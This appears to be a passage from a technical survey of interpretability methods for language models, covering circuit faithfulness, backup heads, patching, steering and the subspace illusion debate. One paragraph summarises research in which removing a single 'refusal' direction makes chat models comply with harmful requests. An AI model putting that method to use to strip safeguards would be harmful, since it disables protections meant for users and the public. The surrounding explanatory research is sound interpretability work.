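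Chen and colleagues use a small network to show how faithfulness and this simpler test of completeness can disagree. Its output is (A₁ AND A₂) + (A₃ OR A₄), which equals 2 when all four inputs are clean.

| Circuit | Output of the circuit alone | Output of the model without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 2 | 1 | Faithful but incomplete |
| A₁, A₃, A₄ | 1 | 0 | Complete by the simpler test but unfaithful |
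| A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄ | 2 | 0 | Faithful and complete |

The first circuit omits A₄, which still produces half of the output when the other three are removed. The second omits A₂. Removing this circuit still breaks both halves of the output, so it passes the simpler test even though it cannot do the task by itself. Both circuits fail Wang and colleagues' definition. Without A₃, for example, the first circuit outputs 1, while the full model still outputs 2.

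Minimality means that the circuit contains no unnecessary parts. Wang and colleagues test this by requiring each component to make a difference once some other part of the circuit has been removed. Removing only one component at a time would not be enough, because A₄ would appear useless while A₃ is still there. Many researchers simply prefer small circuits and, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, typically do not claim to have found the smallest one.

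### Causal scrubbing

A faithful circuit shows which components are enough for a task, but not what they represent. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, also tests a hypothesis about what each component computes. If a component responds only to a certain property of the input, its activation should be interchangeable with its activation on any other input that has the same property. The researcher makes all such replacements at once, replaces the activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis with ones from random inputs, and checks whether the model still performs the task.

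In the Nobel example, the hypothesis might be that the head passes the neuron only the information that the previous word is "Nobel". The researcher can then replace the head's output at "Peace" with its output at "laureate" in "Nobel laureate". If the model stops predicting "Prize", the head was carrying other information that the prediction depends on. An ordinary faithfulness test would not detect this, because it leaves the head's real output in place.

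A hypothesis can still pass too easily. If the hypothesis is that a component depends on the entire input, the only permitted replacement is the original activation, so nothing changes. The result also applies only to the kinds of prompts the researcher used. But for claims about concepts, the method improves on patching between a single pair of prompts. If a site represents only the wrongness of an act, replacing its activation on "Stealing from a friend is" with its activation on "Lying to a friend is" should not change the model's judgement. An activation from a legal but wrong act should work too, and if it doesn't, the site may represent illegality instead.

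## Redundant, backup and relaying components

A patching experiment on a single site can miss a cause when another part of the network can do the same job. The philosopher Ned Hall illustrated the problem with two rock-throwers. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a glass bottle, the rocks arrive together, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have broken it. Philosophers call this overdetermination, where an effect has several causes at once and each is enough by itself. In another version, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. The bottle would still have broken if Suzy hadn't thrown. This is preemption, where one cause forestalls another that would have had the same effect.

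*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that both situations lead researchers to overlook parts of neural networks, because most experiments alter one site and check whether the output changes.

### The two cases in numbers

Suppose two components, A and B, have activations a and b, and the output is min(1, a + b). Both activations are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. This is the OR circuit again, since either component alone is enough for an output of 1.

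In the preemption case, the output is a + b, and A suppresses B. On the clean prompt, a = 1 and B computes 1 − a, so b = 0. Removing A raises b to 1, so the output doesn't change. On the corrupted prompt, neither component can contribute. The table compares these cases with an ordinary sum, (a + b)/2. The output is 1 in every clean run and 0 in every corrupted run.

| | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Restore only A | Restore only B |
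|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Overdetermination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Preemption | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Restoring B fails in the last row because B's saved clean activation is 0. Noising and denoising therefore both miss a backup that is completely inactive in the clean run.

Mueller writes that simple ablation would find the first cause in a case of preemption and miss only the backup. That is true if the backup compensates only partially. With full compensation, as in the table, removing A and letting B respond leaves the output unchanged, so A's total effect is zero. A researcher can still find A by measuring its direct effect, which means removing A while holding B at its clean value of 0. The output then falls to 0.

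Redundancy can also be partial. If a = b = 0.7 in the overdetermined case, removing either component lowers the output from 1 to 0.7, so each seems to contribute only 0.3, even though either alone would produce 0.7. Removing both lowers the output by 1, about 1.7 times the sum of the separate effects.

It isn't always clear which components should count as causes. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) gives the example of Jane, who slips Bob half a lethal dose of poison, while Julie gives him a full one. Bob dies, and would have died even without Jane's half. Under a leading definition of causation by computer scientist Joseph Halpern, Jane's act is not a cause if Julie could have given nothing, but it is a cause if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose. Dyrkolbotn finds it unreasonable that the answer depends on Julie's options,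 and prefers to count anyone who contributed as a cause.

Ablation experiments have the same dependence. Suppose a researcher replaces Julie's activation and then tests Jane's component. If the replacement is zero, Jane's half dose makes no difference, because it can't kill Bob by itself. If the replacement is an average activation equal to half a dose, Jane's half dose determines whether Bob dies. So zero and mean ablation can give different answers even when an experiment changes two sites.

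### Backup heads in the name-completion circuit

The best-known case of preemption in a language model comes from the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified three name mover heads by their direct effect on the output. To check whether they had missed any similar heads, they removed all three at once, replacing each head's activation with its mean over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. The average logit difference between the right and the wrong name, originally 3.56, fell by only 5 per cent.

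Wang and colleagues repeated their search in the altered model and found that other heads had taken over. They labelled the eight with the greatest direct influence "backup name movers". Only four of these had behaved much like name movers before the ablation. Two had copied both names about equally, and the other two had mostly copied the name of the person giving the milk.

Tests of faithfulness can miss backup heads. The full circuit in the paper, which includes the backups, had a logit difference within 0.46 of the whole model's. A smaller circuit, which leaves out the backups and two heads that work against the right answer, came within 0.1, so it looks better on this measure. Its weakness appeared only when Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from it and from the whole model. The whole model then kept working much better than the smaller circuit because it still had its backups.

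### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for similar compensation in a larger model on a different task. They gave Chinchilla 7B, a language model with 32 layers, 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. For each layer, they compared its direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with the total effect of ablating it. They ablated a layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, 15 for each test.

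McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer had a smaller effect on the answer than the layer's own contribution, even though ablation removes that contribution and can also disrupt later layers. When they ablated attention layer 18, for instance, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

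They also found a different kind of compensation. In the intact model, many late MLP blocks lower the logit of the leading answer. When an ablated attention layer no longer promotes that answer, these blocks lower it less.

Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to the logit. When a researcher removes it, a later attention layer raises its contribution from 0.3 to 1.1, and the late MLP blocks change theirs from −1.5 to −0.9. These changes restore 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so the logit falls by only 0.6. The measured effect of the ablation is therefore 30 per cent of what the layer contributed, because later components compensated for the other 70 per cent.

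McGrath and colleagues report that, in the middle layers, the two kinds of compensation together restored an average of about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Backups don't account for the whole figure, because a block that only reduces its opposition to the logit has not taken over the lost layer's function. With depth, the compensation shifts from attention layers towards MLP blocks, and at layer 23 almost all of it came from MLP blocks. Layer 23 was also where a layer's direct effect best predicted the compensation for its loss.

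Why models have backups is unclear. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network and so favors spare capacity. But Chinchilla 7B has backups and was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break components, which would have an effect similar to dropout's.

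### Backups or counterweights?

Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied self-repair, the general name for such compensation, across many components and concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that the compensating components always respond to the ablated component in the same proportion, and that ablation reveals this response rather than triggering it.

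To distinguish the two accounts, they varied how much of a signal they removed. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, the "core", accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set the core's activation to different "doses", written λ. At λ = 1 it has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the value from the same statement with the opposite truth value, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between them. At each dose, they measured how much a later neuron or direction contributed to the verdict, and fitted a straight line:

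contribution = own + γλ

A component with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes 0 in the normal model, 0.5 when half of the core's signal is gone and 1 when all of it is gone (λ = 0). A backup that switches on only after serious damage would stay at 0 for small reductions and then rise. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights. The other 16 had positive slopes and amplify the core's signal. The team fitted the lines at three doses and tested them at two intermediate doses, where the typical error was 9 per cent of the range of a direction's responses.

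This is good evidence against a simple switch in this task. It covers only directions that Ahmad and colleagues selected because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights is little evidence about the rest of the model. The lines also stop fitting at doses beyond −1. Ahmad and colleagues also show that the slopes tend to be steeper where the core's output vector aligns with the weights through which a later direction reads the stream. This alignment helps predict which components will compensate, but a switch would also need it.

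The account fits the late MLP blocks in Chinchilla particularly well. It may also fit backup heads, since seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in GPT-2 small were counterweights. The invented component above would look completely dormant in the normal model even though its slope never changes, so "dormant backup" and "standing counterweight" can describe the same component.

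The amount of signal an ablation removes matters more for interpreting its results than the type of ablation. Zero and mean ablation set the core to a different λ on each prompt, depending on the core's usual activation on that prompt. Two prompts can therefore show different amounts of compensation because the ablation removed different amounts of signal.

### How to find the causes that single ablations miss

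Mueller recommends testing in both directions, as Heimersheim and Nanda do with noising and denoising. The table above shows why this works for overdetermination. For preemption, his more useful suggestion is to inject a high activation into an inactive component. This can reveal a backup if the researcher can choose a realistic activation for it.

Changing several sites together is more direct, but the number of combinations is enormous. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with the full model after removing random sets of heads, and then after removing whole classes such as the name movers. The logit differences of the circuit and the model stayed close in both tests. They then built sets one head at a time, always adding the head that widened the gap most, and found sets that left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart, which is 87 per cent of the full model's original logit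 difference of 3.56. Even this unusually thorough circuit was therefore incomplete.

If one of the redundant causes is already known, the search is much easier. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known set of heads, and measure how much its effect grows:

score = effect with the known heads removed − effect in the intact model

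A component's effect is how far ablating it shifts the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary. In the preemption example, B has an effect of 0 while A is present and 1 after A is removed, so it scores 1. Irrelevant components score 0, as do components that matter equally in both conditions. Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups cannot be distinguished from irrelevant components by their activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model.

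They tested the method on the name-completion circuit. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, or 11 per cent of its initial 2.57. The original figure was 5 per cent, but that was measured from a different starting value and with the heads set to a mean instead of to zero. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest. When they ranked the other 141 heads by the new score, a random backup ranked above a random non-backup 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best ranking based only on the intact model.

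That comparison favours the new method somewhat, because the original researchers picked the eight backups by their influence after removing the name movers. But two other measures taken after the removal reached only 76 and 77 per cent, so comparing the two conditions does seem to help. Gong and colleagues also tried removing other sets of three heads, at similar depths, whose removal did similar damage. The score then found the backups no better than chance, at 40 per cent, which suggests that these heads respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. Someone must still supply the first set of heads to remove, so the method helps little when two causes mask each other's effects from the start.

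Mueller himself wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although preemption was well attested. Contributions to the residual stream usually add up, so two components that each supply half of a logit difference both have a visible effect, as in the first row of the table. Groups of neurons that promote the same answer would be a natural place to look for exceptions.

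A threshold can exclude components from a published circuit even when their contributions are additive. If ten heads each supply 10 per cent of an effect and the researcher keeps only components that supply at least 15 per cent, the circuit will contain none of them. Mueller makes a similar point that thresholds turn continuous effects back into yes-or-no classifications. He also objects to accepting a few missed causes in exchange for a manageable search. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the missed causes will not be a random sample.

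### The hiker and the boulder

Chains of causes raise a separate difficulty. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking. But the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived without it. This kind of dependence is therefore not transitive.

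A network can have the same structure. Suppose an early component's activation, A, raises a later component's activation, B, but also lowers the output by another route, so that B = A and the output is 1 − A + B. When A = 1, the output is 1. Setting B to 0 while A stays at 1 changes the output to 0, but setting A to 0 also sets B to 0 and leaves the output at 1. An experiment that measures only the output would therefore keep B and discard A, even though A causes B.

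Mueller thinks this should be common, since an early component usually affects the output through many routes. The exception is when all of A's influence has to pass through a bottleneck. The entire residual stream after a layer might be such a bottleneck, but a single neuron or head rarely would be.

Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small open language model. Earlier researchers had used features from a sparse autoencoder to trace how the model continues numbered lists. Their circuit contained a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, with nothing leading into it. Mueller repeated the analysis to explain that feature's activation instead of the model's output. He found features for particular numbers in the earliest layer, then features for lists of numbers, then features for *increasing* lists. This explains where the layer 3 feature gets its information. It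 doesn't show that the earlier features had cancelling effects, because their effects on the output may just have been too small for them to be included in the original circuit.

Including every local dependence would make circuits unreadable. The new analysis also found features that respond to numbers in citations, which probably reflect the choice of texts more than how the model counts. Mueller recommends keeping some local causes if the aim is to understand how a model builds a concept, and using varied texts to filter out incidental ones. Effects on the output may be enough for someone who only wants to know which components to remove.

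### Where information passes and where it is stored

A component can also have a large effect without containing the knowledge that the behaviour depends on. Suppose an MLP block at "Colosseum" adds information about Rome to the residual stream, and an attention head copies it to the last word. Noising the head breaks the answer and denoising it restores the answer, even though the head only relays the information. It would copy information about Paris in the same way, and its weights don't contain the link between the Colosseum and Rome.

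The most influential attempt to find where models store facts was causal tracing, the noise-based patching method Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. Its results pointed to MLP blocks in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. They took this as a guide to where the fact is stored and edited the weights there to change the model's answer. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that the fact was stored there.

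Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that this inference was unsafe, because the sites with the strongest effects in causal tracing were not the best places to edit. A successful edit in the traced layer therefore doesn't confirm that the fact was stored there, since edits elsewhere may work as well or better. Mueller raises the possibility that overlooked causes account for part of the mismatch. A simpler explanation is that each layer adds to a stream that all later layers read, so an edit can override a fact at many points, including ones that had no part in storing it. Causal tracing measures which activations carry the information on a given prompt, so its results need not match those of editing, which tests which weights can change the answer.

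### Patching weights

To answer a question about weights, a researcher can patch the weights directly. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take two versions of a model with the same architecture, such as Llama-3.2-3B before and after training to follow instructions. They give both versions the same prompt, copy the weights of one head or neuron from the trained version into the base version, and measure how much of the difference between the two versions this removes.

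Because following an instruction affects a whole reply, they don't score a single next token. They first compute a contrastive vector from prompts with and without the instruction, for example an instruction to answer in capital letters. The score then compares how closely the residual stream points along this vector:

score = (patched similarity − base similarity) / (trained similarity − base similarity)

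For comparison, they patched activations from the trained version into the base version on the same prompts. In the capital-letters task, the two methods selected largely different components. Activation patching favoured attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching favoured neurons in early layers.

Further tests suggest why. Ablating a few of the heads ranked highest by activation patching badly damaged performance, but copying those heads' trained weights into the base model recovered little of it. The neurons chosen by weight patching did better on both tests. Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons are likely sources of the trained behaviour and that the middle heads gather and route their output. To support this, they traced which neurons feed the 20 highest-ranked heads. On average across six tasks in the 3-billion-parameter model, weight patching had also selected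 35 per cent of those neurons. This overlap is not fully independent evidence, because the tracing uses the same changes in weights.

The early neurons also acted collectively. No single neuron accounted for the behaviour, but it collapsed suddenly when a fairly small group was removed. Redundancy would produce this pattern, but so could the scoring, which classed each reply as either in capitals or not.

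Sun and colleagues also used their scores to combine specialised versions of Llama 2 13B, giving each version more influence over the components that mattered most to its speciality. This method had the highest average over six tests in three of four combinations. For coding and instruction following, it averaged 37.8, against 34.5 for the next best method. All of that lead came from the instruction-following test, where it scored 54.0 and no other method scored above 40.3. On the other five tests, it averaged 34.5 and the next best method overall averaged 34.8. The scores used to combine the models seem to have identified weights that matter for following instructions, but the results give less reason to trust them for other abilities.

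Testing every neuron with exact weight patching took about 25 hours for the smallest model and 20 days for the largest, on three graphics cards. A gradient-based estimate, similar to attribution patching, took under half a minute for each. The estimate matched the exact method on 80 per cent of the top 1,000 neurons in the smallest model but only 49 per cent in the largest.

Even with faster computation, weight patching would give a score of zero to weights that are the same in both models, just as activation patching does to unchanged activations. If the base model could already write in capitals and training only taught it when to do so, weight patching would find the weights that control when the model uses capitals but miss the ones that let it write them. Sun and colleagues therefore describe the sources they find as relative to the pair of models. They also had to restrict the study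 to six kinds of instruction for which the contrastive vector worked reliably.

### Heads that drive a task and heads that encode its concept

The component with the largest effect may also fail to represent a concept in a general way. *Causality ≠ Invariance* tested this with seven relations between words, such as opposites, synonyms and plurals. Each prompt showed a few examples of a relation and asked for one more. The prompts came in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice in English.

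The study ranked attention heads in two ways. The first ranking used activation patching to measure how much a head's activation from a normal prompt raises the probability of the right answer when inserted into a prompt with scrambled examples. The second measured, across 1,050 prompts, whether a head's outputs were more alike when two prompts shared a relation, regardless of format. Summing the outputs of the top heads in the first ranking gives a "function vector", and summing those in the second gives a "concept vector".

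In four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the two rankings shared none of their top five heads and between zero and four of their top 20. For one relation, the function vectors from open questions and from multiple choice were nearly orthogonal, so they carried a great deal of information about the format.

The difference also appeared in steering. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed English opposites with translations into French and ended with "salty". Without steering, the model favoured the French translation. The table shows the largest percentage-point increase in any token's probability after the researchers added a vector for opposites.

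| Format that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su", the start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice in English | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

Function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, but concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed. Concept vectors had almost no effect on a prompt without examples, so they seem able to strengthen a relation that the prompt's examples already demonstrate but not to introduce one.

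Within a single format, function vectors distinguish opposites from synonyms, so it would be too strong to conclude that the influential heads don't represent the relation. But the heads that make the model produce opposites are different from the concept heads, which represent *opposite* in the same way across formats. Patching finds only the former, and even patching between formats did not pick out the concept heads.

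*Causality ≠ Invariance* leaves open what the concept heads do. They might detect the relation and pass it to the function heads, or they might be a backup circuit that does little while the function heads are working. Ablating the concept heads before and after removing the function heads, as Gong and colleagues did for the name movers, would help distinguish these possibilities. If the concept heads are backups, ablating them should have a larger effect once the function heads are gone.

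## Adding, removing and patching directions

The concept-vector experiment steered a model by adding a vector to its residual stream. A researcher can also remove a direction from an activation, or patch the activation along that direction only. All three interventions change only how far the activation extends along the direction, so they can test a claim such as "the model represents truth along this direction" more precisely than patching a whole component.

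### Three formulas

Let h be the activation and u a direction of length 1, so h·u is the projection of h onto u. The table shows the result of each intervention on the earlier example, in which h is (3, 1, 2), u is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the projection is 3.4. The patch uses the projection from another run, whose activation h′ is (1, 4, 0) and whose projection is 0.6.

| Intervention | Formula | Result | New projection |
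|---|---|---|---|
| Adding (steering), with v = u and a = 2 | h + av | (4.2, 1, 3.6) | 5.4 |
| Removing (directional ablation) | h − (h·u)u | (0.96, 1, −0.72) | 0 |
| Patching along u | h + (h′·u − h·u)u | (1.32, 1, −0.24) | 0.6 |

Removing a direction tests whether it is necessary. As with neurons, the result depends on the replacement value, so setting the projection to its mean can be safer than setting it to 0. Later layers can also write the direction back into the residual stream, so researchers often remove it at every layer.

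Patching along a direction can test necessity (by noising) or sufficiency (by denoising).

Adding a vector shows that a push of a certain size is sufficient to produce a behaviour. It doesn't show that the projections that occur in ordinary text are sufficient, because the researcher can make the push much larger than any natural difference. Subtracting the vector doesn't test whether the direction is necessary, because it can push the activation past neutral to the opposite extreme.

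Arditi and colleagues combined two of these tests in 2024. Removing a single direction made open chat models comply with harmful requests, which is evidence that refusal depends on that direction. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, which is evidence that it can also be used to control refusal.

### Truth and sentiment

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) helped popularise the idea that a model might represent an abstract property along one direction. Marks and Tegmark calculated a direction for truth by subtracting the mean activation on false statements from the mean on true ones. Adding this direction to the activations of Llama 2 models as they judged simple factual statements made them treat false statements as true, and subtracting it made them treat true statements as false. The mean difference changed the models' judgements more than a trained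 probe's direction did, although the two classified statements about equally well.

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges and colleagues found that removing one sentiment direction reduced a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews by 76 per cent. On a balanced test, for example, a reduction of that size would lower accuracy from 90 per cent to about 60 per cent. Removing the direction only at commas reduced above-chance accuracy by 36 per cent, so the model had apparently gathered information about sentiment at tokens that express none.

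Cho and colleagues ran a more recent steering experiment with useful controls. Without steering, Qwen2-7B answered 56 per cent of 617 held-out questions wrongly. Subtracting the correctness direction at a strength of 5 raised this to 61 per cent, and adding it at the same strength lowered it to 52, a total shift of 9.1 percentage points. At that strength, a random direction changed the rate by only 0.8 points and a direction at right angles to the learned one by 0.3. In six models, the effect of the learned direction ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points. The effect is modest but specific to the learned direction.

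It is less clear whether this direction represents truth in general. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which is built around popular misconceptions. When Cho and colleagues applied probes trained on TruthfulQA to HaluEval, a different test of false answers, the probes had AUCs between 0.18 and 0.47, which is worse than guessing. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, and its direction was nearly at right angles to the first (absolute cosine 0.08). Training on several datasets together made probes transfer much better in the larger models, but the steering experiment used a direction learned from one kind of falsehood.

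### Distributed alignment search

These studies found a direction by comparing activations and then tested it with an intervention. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the intervention to find the direction. The researcher states a hypothesis about a variable the model computes, then uses training to find the direction that has the predicted effect when patched.

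The name-completion task provides an example. In Wang and colleagues' account, some attention heads in GPT-2 small detect whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers use this signal to attend to the other name. In Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, the search for the signal's direction goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose a site, such as the residual stream after layer 8 at the last token, and start with a random direction u.
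2. Run the model on "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to" and on the same text with "Mary and John". The right answer to both is "Mary".
3. Patch along u from the first run into the second. If u carries the signal, the model should now ignore the first name instead of the second and wrongly answer "John".
4. Use gradients to adjust u, but not the model, so that the patch favours "John" more strongly. For pairs with the names in the same order, adjust u so that the model keeps answering "Mary".
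5. Repeat this for many pairs, then test u on sentences with new names, objects and wording.

Researchers find a subspace by training several orthogonal directions and patching along all of them. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patched runs in which the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts.

DAS can find a variable that no single neuron carries. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a small network trained on a logical task about whether pairs of items match. The network carried out an intuitive step-by-step algorithm exactly, but its intermediate variables were visible only along directions that mixed many neurons.

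Cho and colleagues used DAS to estimate how many dimensions correctness occupies. They varied the number of directions from 1 to 32 in five models, and the score was highest with between one and five. They conclude that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect. This bound is fragile because a 32-dimensional subspace can contain the best five-dimensional one, so a lower score with 32 directions may only mean that training overfitted. They also score the result by AUC for predicted correctness, so it is weaker evidence about the model's own answers than their steering experiment.

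DAS trains a direction to pass a patching test, so passing that test is weaker evidence than it would be for a direction found another way.

### The subspace illusion

Suppose an activation has two coordinates and is always (x, 0), where x is 1 or −1 depending on the prompt. The rest of the model uses only the second coordinate, so its output is 0 whatever x is.

We now patch from x = 1 into x = −1 along the direction (1, 1)/√2. The activations are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with projections 1/√2 and −1/√2. The projections differ by √2, so the patch adds √2 times the direction, or (1, 1). This changes the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1) and raises the output from 0 to 1. A researcher who tried only this patch would conclude that the direction carries x to the output. But patching the whole activation gives (1, 0) and leaves the output at 0.

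The direction passes the test by combining two unrelated properties. The first coordinate differs between the prompts but doesn't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. The second could affect the output but never varies, so they call it dormant. Patching along the diagonal uses the difference in the first coordinate to change the second.

The MLP blocks of a transformer have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activation can vary with the prompt without affecting the block's output. To look for the illusion, Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on the MLP block in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to name completion. For comparison, they also ran it on the residual stream just after that layer.

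| What the patch changes | Logit difference removed (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Patching along the MLP direction removes almost half of the model's preference for the right name. Most of this effect disappears without the part of the direction that the block's output ignores, and patching the whole block slightly *strengthens* the right answer. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect in both comparisons. (Every part of the stream affects some later component, so "ignored" there means ignored by the three name movers.)

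Another possible explanation is that the MLP block contains two subspaces that both carry the signal and normally cancel out. Patching the whole block would then also do nothing. Makelov and colleagues admit that they cannot rule this out, but they found an even stronger direction of this kind after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. They also argue that such a direction should exist in nearly every MLP block between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it. It would be surprising if all these blocks contained signals that cancelled almost exactly. The result with random weights seems particularly hard to reconcile with a mechanism learned in training.

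The same paper suggests that the illusion could explain why Hase and colleagues were able to edit facts in layers other than the ones that causal tracing picked out. In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, editing a fact by a simple change to an MLP block's output weights is nearly equivalent to intervening along one direction of that block's activations. That intervention also depends on the ignored part, so an edit can succeed by using a dormant route through a block that never stored the fact.

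### Is it an illusion?

Wu and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect later layers, so even a good direction will usually have a component with no effect on those layers.

Wu and colleagues give the example of a network with three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), whose output is twice the second number plus the third. The output is therefore x, and the third number carries it. Patching the third number from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. When they remove the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output, the patch changes the output only to 1.8, so by that test this direction is illusory too, even though it is obviously the right one.

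This depends on whether the part that remains, (0, 0.4, 0.2), is rescaled to length 1. They patch along it at its original, shorter length. Patching along the same direction with length 1 gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the whole effect returns. But their wider point still holds, because the direction that is supposed to be illusory in this network would also pass the rescaled test, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions here. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network, since rotating the axes swaps the two directions' roles.

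The reply also disputes the evidence from real models. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2 per cent of answers, although GPT-2 gets about 92 per cent of them right without intervention. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find anything. They show that a ratio of logit differences can exaggerate a trivial change. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference roughly halves, but the model behaves the same way.

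That example is far from what happened in GPT-2, where the average logit difference was about 3.5. Removing 46.7 per cent of it lowers the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Removing three contributions of that size would change the answer, so it seems wrong to treat the direction as having no effect.

The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to produce one particular answer, which many directions could do without representing anything about the fact. They recommend training on many examples and testing on others, as in the name-completion experiment.

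Much of the dispute is about what counts as an explanation. The MLP direction is a real discovery about what a network *could* compute when someone changes its activations. For learning how GPT-2 completes names, the comparison with the whole block matters more, because it uses an activation that the model actually produces, and that activation doesn't change the answer. The word "illusion" seems fair for anyone who takes the MLP direction as evidence of how GPT-2 completes names.

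### Are steering vectors identifiable?

The ignored directions cause a related problem for steering. In the toy network whose output depends only on the second coordinate, adding (0, 1), (7, 1) or (−7, 1) raises the output by 1. The last two vectors have a cosine of −0.96, so they point in nearly opposite directions but have the same effect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument in general form. For a small push, the change in the logits is approximately aJv, where J is a matrix of gradients showing how each logit responds to each entry of the activation. If the output ignores a direction n, then Jn = 0 and

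J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

so v + n steers the model exactly as v does. Any multiple of n would work too, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors. More prompts don't help if the output ignores n on all of them. The paper concludes that steering results alone cannot justify the claim that a vector represents a concept.

The algebra is right, but its importance depends on how much of the residual stream has no effect on the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate this from 200 prompts, on which the activations of Llama-3.1-8B varied noticeably in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions. However, 200 activations can never vary in more than 199 dimensions. More importantly, a direction in which activations don't vary may be dormant rather than disconnected from the output, and pushing activations along a dormant direction can have a large effect. They acknowledge that they have not checked whether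 the directions without variation are the same as those with no effect on the output. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found no direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that has no effect on any later component.

The experiments were meant to show that the problem is large in practice. Venkatesh and Kurapath built contrastive vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They added a random vector at right angles to v and used classifiers to compare the resulting texts. They measured the difference in Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and treated texts as equivalent if d was below 0.2. The average d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Two independent sets of 100 texts with no real difference would give about 0.11 by chance.

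**The size of the perturbation.** The random vectors in this test had length 1, while v was the raw difference between two means, and the paper doesn't give the length of v. If v had length 10, adding a random vector would turn it by less than 6 degrees. The steering vectors with and without the random vector would then be almost the same, so equal effects wouldn't be evidence that the model ignores some directions.

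A separate test used a perpendicular vector of the same length as v and measured how far the next-token logits moved. For formality in Llama, steering with v moved the logits by a distance of 119, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them a further 64. Across all ten combinations of model and trait, the perpendicular vector moved the logits 54 to 105 per cent as far as v did. These percentages would have been close to zero if the perpendicular vectors had no effect on the output.

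The paper still treats this as evidence of equivalence, because the movement was smaller than the distance between steering with v and steering with a random vector instead. But that replacement both removes v and adds a random vector. If these two changes move the logits at right angles to each other, Pythagoras's theorem predicts a distance of √(119² + 64²), or about 135, for formality in Llama, which is close to the 137 the paper reports. The perpendicular vector therefore seems to affect the output about as much as any other random vector of the same length.

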